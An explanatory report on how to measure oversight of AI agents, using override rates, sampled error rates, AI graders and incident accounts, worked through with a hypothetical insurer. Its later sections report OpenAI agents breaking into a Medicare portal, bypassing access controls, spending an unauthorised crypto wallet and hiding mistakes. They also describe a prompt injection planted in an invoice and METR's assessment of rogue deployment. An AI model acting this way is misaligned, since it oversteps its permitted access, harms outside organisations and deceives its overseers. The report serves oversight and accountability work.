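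The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in 67% of those. They overrode a correct AI diagnosis less than 1% of the time. By the override formula, their override rate would have been about 7%, nearly all of it justified. Clinicians working with the AI also did better than the AI alone, so human review was worth having.

The 45.5% figure probably overstates the bias somewhat. People who read the same scan twice don't always give the same answer, and in about 60 readings the clinicians moved from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong. The experiment also took place outside a real clinic, with one question per scan and no patient waiting. Two details are still useful to anyone designing a report. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, so asking reviewers whether they rely on an agent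 too much can't replace testing them. Their average reading time also fell from 14 seconds to 9.4 while their accuracy rose, so faster review isn't always less accurate.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a harsher result from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

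These 12 mammograms were in effect seeded cases. The catch rates they produced, as low as one error in five, were well below the 67% in the knee experiment, even though both experiments gave trained doctors wrong suggestions about radiological images. An insurer therefore has to measure its own catch rate and can't rely on one from another study.

### Reviewing agents instead of single answers

The doctors in those experiments had one suggestion to check at a time, whereas an agent may produce a plan, dozens of tool calls and a long result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They mostly reviewed the result, and they used shortcuts. Some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they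 checked the plan instead of the code. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd.

They also tended to trust the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit." A log of that work would show complete human review and perhaps no overrides, exactly like the log of an expert who had checked good code.

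However, much of the developers' control involved no overrides. They listed actions that the agent must never take, worked out plans with it in advance, and broke large jobs into small pieces that were easier to check. A low override rate can therefore result from careful preparation. When an agent went wrong, one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again, which a log might record as two separate jobs. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks, so people supervising longer jobs may behave differently.

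Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who stop doing a task gradually lose the skill and context they need to judge it, and people who approve one prompt after another stop reading them. Developers may then treat those careless approvals as evidence of success and train the next version on them. The agent would learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. If this happened at the insurer, the override rate would fall quarter after quarter, and management could easily present the decline as progress.

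One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often partway through a plan that is hard to follow. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but reviewers would still need the attention and skill to use them.

The position paper draws partly on developers' own accounts and on research into other kinds of automation, and it doesn't follow a group of agent reviewers over time. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more often, which doesn't fit easily with a simple decline in oversight, though an interruption isn't the same as a caught error. Giving the same reviewers seeded cases repeatedly over a year would be a much better test than either source provides.

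### Whether override reports make bad systems look safe

Green takes the criticism further and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. In Green's view, all three approaches assume that people can correct an algorithm's errors, which most research suggests they can't do reliably.

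In some of his examples, people trusted the machine too much. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. In others, people overrode the machine badly. Judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Those overrides would have counted as evidence of active human control.

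Green also argues that a human in the loop gives officials an excuse to adopt a system they should have fixed or rejected, and somebody to blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the police's investigation. So did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green notes that data-protection guidance in Europe and the UK treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated, which makes regular disagreement look like proof of oversight. Insurer A could present its 2,000 overrides to a regulator as proof that its controls work, when they are mostly the result of a bad agent. If the regulator required a minimum override rate, any insurer could reach it by overriding correct decisions. Green argues that if officials don't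 trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

Green himself offers some good replies. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that design can help, for example by making people decide before they see the suggestion. The knee experiment, in which clinicians and AI together beat either alone, is another counterexample. The task may explain part of the difference. A judge can't check at the hearing whether a defendant will commit another crime, but a claims reviewer can check whether a policy covers water damage. There is less reason to expect reviewers to fail when the right answer is available and they have time to look it up.

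These replies do not refute Green's demand for evidence. He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, show that any human oversight they rely on works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. A trial with seeded cases would be an obvious way to meet the second requirement, and the insurer could run one before its agent decided any real claims.

His point about blame also applies to publishing the results. A table of catch rates by named reviewer would make it easy to fault the person with 65 seconds per claim and overlook the executive who set the workload. The insurer should report catch rates by team, next to the number of claims each reviewer handles per hour.

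### California's disengagement reports

California has tried publishing something close to an override count. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode, often because a test driver takes over. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules, the old requirement covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

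A disengagement count rises when the car drives badly and also when the driver is careful. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt would report more disengagements than one whose drivers waited until the last second, even if both used the same software. A company could also lower its count by moving its tests to empty roads. The DMV has now dropped the reporting requirement because, in its words, it "did not provide meaningful safety insights."

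The replacement rules became final on 28 April 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since the DMV first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. A takeover by a test driver now counts only if the driver is responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the car from reliably doing its part of the driving. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that companies must report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, and that the rules expand collision reporting.

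Most of these additions don't depend on how cautious a human supervisor is. A car brakes hard or gets stuck whether or not anyone was about to take over, and these events can be counted per mile driven. The insurer's nearest equivalents are complaints, late payments and corrections by its accountants, and it should report them alongside its overrides.

But it shouldn't copy California's narrower definition of a takeover. A claims agent that misreads a policy hasn't malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because its software ran normally and reached the wrong answer. If only malfunctions counted, most of insurer A's 1,900 justified overrides could disappear from its report. The insurer would do better to keep counting every override and to record why the reviewer stepped in and whether the reviewer was right.

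## The case for judging agents by sampled output quality

The insurer's customers are affected by the final decision on their claim, whether or not a reviewer changed it. To learn how often those decisions are wrong, an oversight body can ask qualified people to decide a random sample of claims afresh and count the mistakes. Unlike an override rate, the resulting error rate doesn't depend on anyone having noticed a mistake at the time. For example, a careful second review can reveal that the agent misread a clause about water damage, even if the insurer's own reviewers misread it too and the customers who received too little never found out.

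Sampling would also distinguish between the two insurers that both reported a 2% override rate. In 400 randomly chosen claims, A's agent would have proposed about 20 wrong decisions and B's about two. After human review, about 13 of A's final decisions would be wrong and about six of B's. An insurer can get both figures from the same files if its log keeps both the agent's proposal and the final decision.

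The board can get a baseline by running the same check on claims that employees decided before the agent was deployed. A 3% error rate should worry the board if employees used to get 1% wrong, and please it if they got 6% wrong.

### Drawing and judging the sample

The insurer should first choose what to count, and claims are a better unit than tool calls because most tool calls are look-ups that can't harm anybody by themselves. The insurer should also define an error before anyone opens a file. A decision might count as wrong if the policy required a different answer or a payment that differs by more than €10, or if the agent told the customer something false about their rights. If the agent reads the wrong policy but happens to pay the right amount, reviewers should record that separately.

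After the decisions have taken effect, someone outside the claims department draws the sample at random from the complete log. The log must include claims that the agent abandoned or passed to a person, so the insurer should compare it with the list of claims received. If a file is missing, the claim stays in the sample and the report lists it as unverified, because otherwise the department could lower its error rate by losing the files with the worst errors.

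Reviewers should record their own decision before they see the agent's, so that it can't sway them as the wrong diagnoses swayed the clinicians reading knee scans. They can read the agent's reasoning afterwards to find out what went wrong. Researchers take similar care when they check AI graders. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, three experts labelled 100 records of agent work without seeing the grader's verdicts. They had the same information as the grader, so any disagreement came from differences in judgement.

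Reviewers make mistakes too. A second person should therefore judge some of the claims, say 100 of the 400, without knowing the first person's answer. The share of matching answers is a poor measure of their agreement when errors are rare. Two reviewers who each marked 3% of claims as wrong completely at random would still agree on about 94% of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

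A chance-corrected measure of agreement is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. A hundred claims would contain only about three errors, so the second reviewer should also get every claim the first marked as wrong, mixed in with the others. A third person can settle the disagreements, and the report should include the number of disagreements.

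Reviewing a sample of outputs does not take much staff time. At half an hour each, 500 reviews take 250 hours, about a seventh of the time four full-time claims reviewers work in a quarter.

### What 400 claims can show

Suppose that the reviewers find 12 errors in 400 final decisions. The best estimate of the error rate is 3.0%, but another random draw might easily have contained eight errors or 17. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If p is the share of errors in the sample, n is the number of claims checked, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are:

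(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 errors in 400, this gives an error rate of about 1.7% to 5.2%, or roughly 1,700 to 5,200 wrong decisions by the insurer in the quarter. That range is wide, but the board knew far less before. The width of the range depends almost entirely on how many claims people check, not how many the agent decides, so checking 400 out of ten million claims would give a range of nearly the same width. Halving the width requires checking four times as many claims. For example, 48 errors in 1,600 claims would give about 2.3% to 4.0%.

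Boards should be cautious about celebrating small improvements. Insurer A's final error rate of 3.2% is twice Insurer B's, but samples of 400 claims would often fail to show a clear difference. An assessor would need about 1,400 claims from each insurer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A sample with no errors is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Finding no errors in 300 claims is therefore compatible with a true error rate near 1%, or 1,000 wrong decisions a quarter.

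Irreversible actions need their own sample. A simple sample of 400 would contain only about four of the 1,000 claims that involve one, which is far too few. The insurer could check 300 of those claims and 400 of the rest, with results like these:

| Group | Claims in the quarter | Claims checked | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an irreversible action | 1,000 | 300 | 15 | 5.0% |
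| All others | 99,000 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% |
| Both, weighted by claims in the quarter | 100,000 | 700 | 27 | 3.0% |

The insurer's overall error rate is the average of each group's rate, weighted by the group's share of all claims. Dividing 27 errors by the 700 claims checked would give the wrong figure, 3.9%, because irreversible decisions make up 43% of the claims checked but only 1% of all claims. The weighted rate hardly changes when the irreversible group gets worse, so the board also needs that group's own rate. Even if the 300 irreversible decisions checked contained no errors, as many as eight of the full 1,000 could plausibly be wrong, so checking all 1,000 may be worth the extra time.

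### Adding an AI grader

An AI grader, which researchers usually call an LLM judge, is a language model that reads an agent's work and marks it right or wrong. It can read thousands of claims for less than people would charge to read a few hundred. Suppose the insurer's grader reads 10,000 randomly drawn claims and marks 460 (4.6%) as wrong. A Wilson interval around that figure is narrow, from about 4.2% to 5.0%, but it only accounts for chance in which claims were drawn, not for the grader's mistakes.

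To measure those mistakes, the insurer has the grader mark the 400 claims that people have already checked, which come from the same log.

| | People: wrong | People: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: wrong | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Grader: right | 2 | 379 | 381 |
| Total | 12 | 388 | 400 |

The grader marked 19 claims as wrong where people found 12 errors, so it overstated the error rate by seven in 400, or 1.75 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference subtracts that bias from the result of the large sample:

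corrected rate = grader's rate in the large sample − average of (grader's verdict − human verdict) in the checked sample

A verdict counts as 1 for wrong and 0 for right. Here the corrected rate is 4.6% − 1.75% = 2.85%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased (right on average) for samples of any size. This holds even if the grader is inaccurate, as long as both samples are drawn at random from the same claims and the human verdicts are correct.

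A bad grader still reduces precision, because the bias of seven in 400 is itself an estimate. The corrected interval runs from about 1.2% to 4.5%, roughly as wide as the one from the 400 human checks alone. The grader's verdicts matched the human ones on 97% of claims, but its 11 mistakes nearly equal the agent's 12 errors, so its 10,000 verdicts added almost no precision. Versions of the method that give an unreliable grader less weight do better. With the best weight, the estimate would be modestly more precise, equivalent to using about 670 human checks instead of 400.

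Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the rule of thumb that a grader is worth using if the square of its correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The insurer's grader just qualifies, at about 0.42. Arawjo's software will not correct a grader with fewer than 15 human labels. An insurer with a 3% error rate needs many more, because 15 of its claims would probably contain no errors.

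Arawjo also warns researchers never to run statistical tests on a grader's raw scores, however well the grader agrees with people. Graders tend to give higher scores to longer and more confident answers. If an update made the insurer's agent write longer letters, its scores might rise even though its decisions were no better, and grading more claims would only make the false result look more certain. In Arawjo's simulations with numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect." The risk did not disappear with right-or-wrong verdicts.

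Graders may be more useful for finding errors than for counting them. About half of the claims that the insurer's grader marked as wrong were wrong, so having people check 100 of them would find about 53 errors, compared with three in a random hundred. Those cases would help the insurer work out why its agent fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise recommends choosing how many human checks to make for each kind of verdict. The insurer must then weight the results, or its error rate would appear to be 53%.

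### How well AI graders judge agents

Graders have scored very well in some recent tests on agent work. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a grader matched a human on 96% of 941 decisions about whether an agent had met particular requirements, with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.91. Two runs of the same grader disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile phones, reports 95.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.89 on 100 records of agent work.

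These scores don't transfer directly to an agent that is usually right. The agreement and kappa in *SkillForgeBench* together imply that roughly a quarter of the decisions had the less common answer. At the insurer, the agent gets only about 3% of claims wrong. A grader that disagreed with people on 4% of all claims would make more mistakes than the agent it was checking.

Some results are also weaker than they first appear. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the grader. The grader in *ParaAgent* (2026) matched human labels on 89% of verdicts about quality, but only 83% about faithfulness and 81% about usefulness. The researchers still considered it reliable enough to use as a reward for training the agent. That may be reasonable for training, but a regulator shouldn't accept the same grader's raw error count.

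Long tasks are harder to grade. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 pieces of work by coding agents, and the majority decided. Graders agreed strongly with these labels on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had tampered with its environment. The graders struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined effect. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists some ways a grader can go wrong here. It may prefer a longer record even when the extra steps add nothing, or miss a call to a nonexistent tool or a wrong value passed to a real one. At the insurer, that value could be the amount of a payment. A claims grader should therefore get narrow questions it can check against the file, such as whether the policy was in force on the day of the damage, and people should judge the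 rest.

### Food assistance in the United States

The US government has long used sampled error rates to judge how states run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. State agencies decide who qualifies and for how much, and reviewers recheck a random sample of cases each year. According to Ballotpedia's *USDA releases SNAP error rate data*, an error is a benefit that goes to an ineligible household, is the wrong amount, or results from misapplied rules.

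The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) announced in June that the national error rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62%, down from 10.93% the year before. The rate measures money rather than cases, and it adds underpayments to overpayments, so a state that pays one family $100 too much and another $100 too little has made $200 of errors. USDA's full release puts the national total at $10.1 billion. The insurer should publish a similar figure beside its share of wrong decisions, since a €5 slip and a wrongly refused €50,000 claim count equally in that share.

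Under a 2025 law, a state with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of its residents' benefits, in most cases from as early as October 2027. States above the threshold must also send USDA a plan to correct the causes of their errors. Only ten states, including Nebraska at 5.9%, were below 6% in 2025, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*.

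Under a threshold like this, small differences between samples can have large consequences. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, calls the rates "complex, sensitive measures that can fluctuate significantly." It has an interest in saying so, since its members may have to pay, but any sampled rate has a margin of error. A state measured at 5.9% could easily have measured 6.1% with a different sample. A regulator that fines insurers for error rates could reduce this problem by acting only when the whole confidence interval is above the limit, or by increasing the penalty gradually with the error rate.

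States have also been able to manipulate the rates, because their own employees review the sampled cases first and federal staff recheck only some of them. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle US Justice Department claims that they had biased these reviews and collected bonuses for low error rates they hadn't achieved. USDA published no national rate for 2015 or 2016 because it could not trust the states' data. The states had a random sample and a detailed rulebook, but the reviewers worked for the agencies that stood to gain. The insurer's reviewers should therefore report to someone other than the head of claims, and an outside assessor should redo some of their reviews, including some of files they marked as correct.

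### Error rates for automated moderation in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a closer precedent for AI agents because it requires online platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of the automated systems that remove or restrict posts. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. If 1% of those automated removals were mistakes, TikTok would have wrongly removed nearly a million uploads.

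European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, which the largest platforms first used for July to December 2025. It asks for three figures. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, precision is the share of removed posts that really broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results for eight social media platforms, including these:

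| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

YouTube's two figures very likely measure different things. Taken literally, they would mean that its moderation software catches 15 out of every 10,000 rule-breaking items that users post, but nearly every bad advertisement. Facebook's row shows why accuracy is a poor headline measure. A system that misses half of all rule-breaking posts can still be right almost 100% of the time if such posts are rare, just as the insurer's grader could reach 97% agreement by marking every claim as right.

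The template standardizes the names of the measures but not how companies produce them. It doesn't prescribe a sampling method, and it lets each company justify its choice of indicator in a comments column. TikTok reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, before the template applied, and 91.8% for the second half. These two percentages don't show whether its software got worse or the drop came from the change in reporting.

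Even one company can use several definitions. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers the first half of 2025, before the common template applied. For Maps, people checked a random sample of contributions and found that 88% of automated decisions were correct (95% interval, 81% to 92%). For its app store, Google instead reported that developers had won appeals against less than 1% of automated actions. The same figure for Shopping was under 0.05%, but 71% of the Shopping appeals Google closed had succeeded. For YouTube, Google estimated that rule-breaking videos received 0.14% to 0.15% of views in the second quarter.

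The insurer should copy the Maps figure, which is the least flattering, because it doesn't depend on anyone appealing. Maps also published a figure for each language, from 72% for Maltese to 94% for Norwegian and Greek. An insurer that works in several languages should do the same, since the average could hide a group of customers whose cases its agent often gets wrong.

Trujillo and colleagues found other obstacles to comparison. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave accuracy by country when the template asked for it by language, and Pinterest gave neither. YouTube reported that it had acted on its own initiative against users' content about 30 million times under its terms of service, but the EU's public database of moderation decisions contained only about 170,000 such actions. The researchers couldn't tell which number was closer to the truth. They recommend clearer definitions and automatic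 checks before publication. A regulator of AI agents could go further and prescribe the unit, the sampling method and the minimum number of human checks, so that error rates from different reports can be compared.

### Rare harms, disputed answers and checks that agents notice

Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters. If the agent makes one catastrophic payment in 100,000 claims, a random sample of 400 has a 0.4% chance of including it. Checking 300 of the 1,000 irreversible decisions raises that chance to 30%, which is still too low to rely on, so a report needs separate accounts of serious incidents. Sampling is also slow if the board gets one result a quarter. The insurer could instead check about 30 claims a week. It would normally find about one error, so four or five in one week would be good reason to look for a new fault.

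Another objection is that people may disagree about the right answer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of how AI agents plan scientific experiments, experts' scores for the same pieces of reasoning had a correlation of only 0.651. The grader's scores had correlations of 0.590 and 0.723 with theirs. A low score for such a grader may be due as much to the question as to the grader. Insurance claims are easier to judge than experiment plans because there is a written policy, but reviewers will still disagree about what a damaged carpet was worth.

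The insurer can report disagreement among reviewers. If they agree that 12 decisions in 400 were wrong and remain divided on another eight, the error rate is 3.0% without the disputed decisions and 5.0% with them. A large gap would suggest that the policy is unclear, which the insurer ought to fix whether people or an AI agent decide its claims. For work in which experts rarely agree, an error rate has little meaning, and a board would do better to look at complaints and consequences.

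Agents might also behave better when they detect a check. This is a serious problem for tests before release and for seeded cases, which an agent might recognise as artificial. It matters less here, because the insurer draws its sample from real claims after the agent has decided them, so the agent has nothing to detect. But every claim must have some chance of selection. If the insurer only checked payments above €10,000, an agent that learned the rule could be careless with smaller ones.

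An agent can still influence a later check through the records it writes. This is a practical concern, since some of OpenAI's agents left themselves instructions to hide mistakes. If reviewers see only the agent's summary of a medical report, they may confirm a wrong decision because the summary left out the page with evidence against it. Reviewers need the original documents, from a system that the agent can read but not change.

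## The case for incident accounts and reasoned risk assessments

Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a repair invoice, and the insurer's agent follows it and sends 12 payments to the wrong bank account. Twelve mistakes in 100,000 claims barely change the error rate, and a random sample of 400 would probably miss them all. But other fraudsters could use the same trick on any claim, so the board needs to hear about it more urgently than about the 3% of claims that the agent gets wrong in ordinary ways.

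The main reason to build reports around incidents is that the worst failures are often ones nobody had thought to measure. Rates work well for errors that are frequent, similar and known in advance. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about tests before release, which can only cover failures that someone anticipated. People can learn the same lessons from near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. Other high-risk industries track near misses routinely, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

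Incident accounts cover only what has already gone wrong, so boards and regulators also need a reasoned risk assessment, which is a written argument about what could still go wrong and why the organisation expects its safeguards to prevent it.

### What an incident account should contain

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the changes OpenAI made after this and similar cases.

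| What the account should cover | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| What happened | The agent made the server carry out its instructions without a password, read internal files and retrieved non-public data |
| How someone found it | OpenAI reviewed its records of past agent runs |
| Delay before discovery | Up to 54 days |
| Delay before notification | At least another 29 days |
| Harm | OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information, or deleted data |
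| Cause | A flaw in the portal, and an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models |
| Correction | The Australian agency began securing the portal; OpenAI cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation |
| Search for similar cases | OpenAI's review covered "billions" of evaluation and training runs |

The two delays need separate figures because they have different remedies. Better monitoring would shorten the first, but the second began when OpenAI already knew about the breach. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, about three months after the breach. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too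 long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the delay infuriated Australian officials. The government caused part of that delay, which a named contact who had to confirm receipt could have prevented.

An account should also include how the incident was discovered, because this shows which controls worked. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff realised that their agents had broken out a second time only when Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked. If the insurer learns of most incidents from customers' complaints, its monitoring is weak, however few incidents there are.

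Causes are harder to establish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. System factors include the agent's training, contextual factors include its tools and any instructions an attacker has planted, and cognitive errors include misreading a request. In the invoice fraud, the hidden text and the agent's permission to pay were contextual factors, and treating the text as an order was a cognitive error. If the insurer's account listed only fraud as the cause, the board might approve stricter checks on customers and leave the agent unchanged. The paper also separates what organisations should report from what they should keep for investigators who ask. The insurer could then send its regulator a two-page report and keep the full logs, which contain medical details, in case of an investigation.

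The first version of an account is often incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic both later admitted that their agents had done more than the companies first reported, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Sidhu and colleagues therefore propose a template that links initial, follow-up and final reports, and in which reporters mark dates and numbers of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. They also define the template's terms, whereas the European Commission's draft template includes an incident's "end date" without specifying whether this means the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If the insurer corrected its agent in March but didn't repay customers until June, it could report either date.

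### Which events count as incidents

Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions that lawmakers and incident databases use. The last column below shows how each definition fits the known facts of the Medicare breach, regardless of where each law applies.

| Definition | What it covers | Would the breach count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Probably |
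| AIAAIC, another public database | Sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm | Probably, once public |
| OECD, an intergovernmental body | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death and certain other serious harms | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | Four kinds of event linked to death, injury or catastrophic risk | Probably not |

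An organisation that reported only what the last two definitions require might therefore never mention an agent breaking into a government computer. SB 53 does cover one kind of event that needn't have harmed anyone. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must judge whether the risk is materially higher. An earlier version of New York's law set a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

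The EU's code of practice for the most capable models has a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories, because it involved no security incident or measurable harm.

A single definition can still produce inconsistent labels. The OECD's monitor sorts news stories into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classes reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and databases as an incident. The classification was less clear in OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), which covers attacks that use planted instructions, like the one in the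 fraudulent invoice. In explaining its assessment of one article, the monitor called the matter a hazard because the article reported no actual harm. For another article on the same subject, it explained that such attacks had already caused harm, including unauthorised emails, and met the criteria for an incident.

Incidents are difficult to count even with an agreed definition. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If the insurer's agent underpays ten thousand customers because it misreads one clause, a report could count one incident or ten thousand. It should give both figures so that readers know how many faults need fixing and how many customers need repaying.

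### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

OpenAI's record in 2026 is a good test of self-reporting. According to Nolan (2026), the company did not confirm that its agents had taken over the German wiki until Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had withheld the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared." That is a poor reason, because readers who see only one example of each kind of failure can't tell whether it happened once or fifty times. Soon afterwards, Fortune (2026) reported new data showing that the agents' activity had been more widespread than previously believed.

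On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases and a procedure for future ones (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving other organisations generally go on a slower track. Employees who think the company is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership.

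By mid-October the series had grown to 19 cases, according to Forlini. Some contain evidence that no outsider could have collected. In June, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used the money to complete a task. In its written reasoning, it questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned." The payment alone would not have shown that the agent had considered the limit and found a reason to disregard it.

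Another case is an even better argument for written accounts. An agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. An AI grader marked some of the agent's responses as correct. A report based on the grader's scores could have counted parts of the break-in as successful work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, warns that if a scoring program misses cheating and rewards it, the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

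But OpenAI's reports came late. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. It added four in October, all from June, and had not known about three of them until August or September. The new deadlines can't shorten the time it takes to discover an incident, because nobody can flag a case they haven't noticed. A breach like the one at Medicare would probably also go on the slow track, because it involves another organisation. Yet that organisation needs the news most urgently, since its system may still be vulnerable.

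The number 19 also doesn't measure how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. One case covers 27 summaries in which a model had inserted instructions, such as to ignore developers' messages, and another covers file uploads in both October and January. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other Australian government systems might have been compromised. OpenAI deserves credit for searching its records and publishing cases that embarrassed it, but it also chose the search method and the cases. A separate investigation lets readers compare the company's version with another. For the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published their own report on the same day as OpenAI.

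### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the fullest example so far of an outside risk assessment covering several AI companies. METR could use the strongest models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had in-house, and could read those models' unedited written reasoning. The four companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, but had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

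METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

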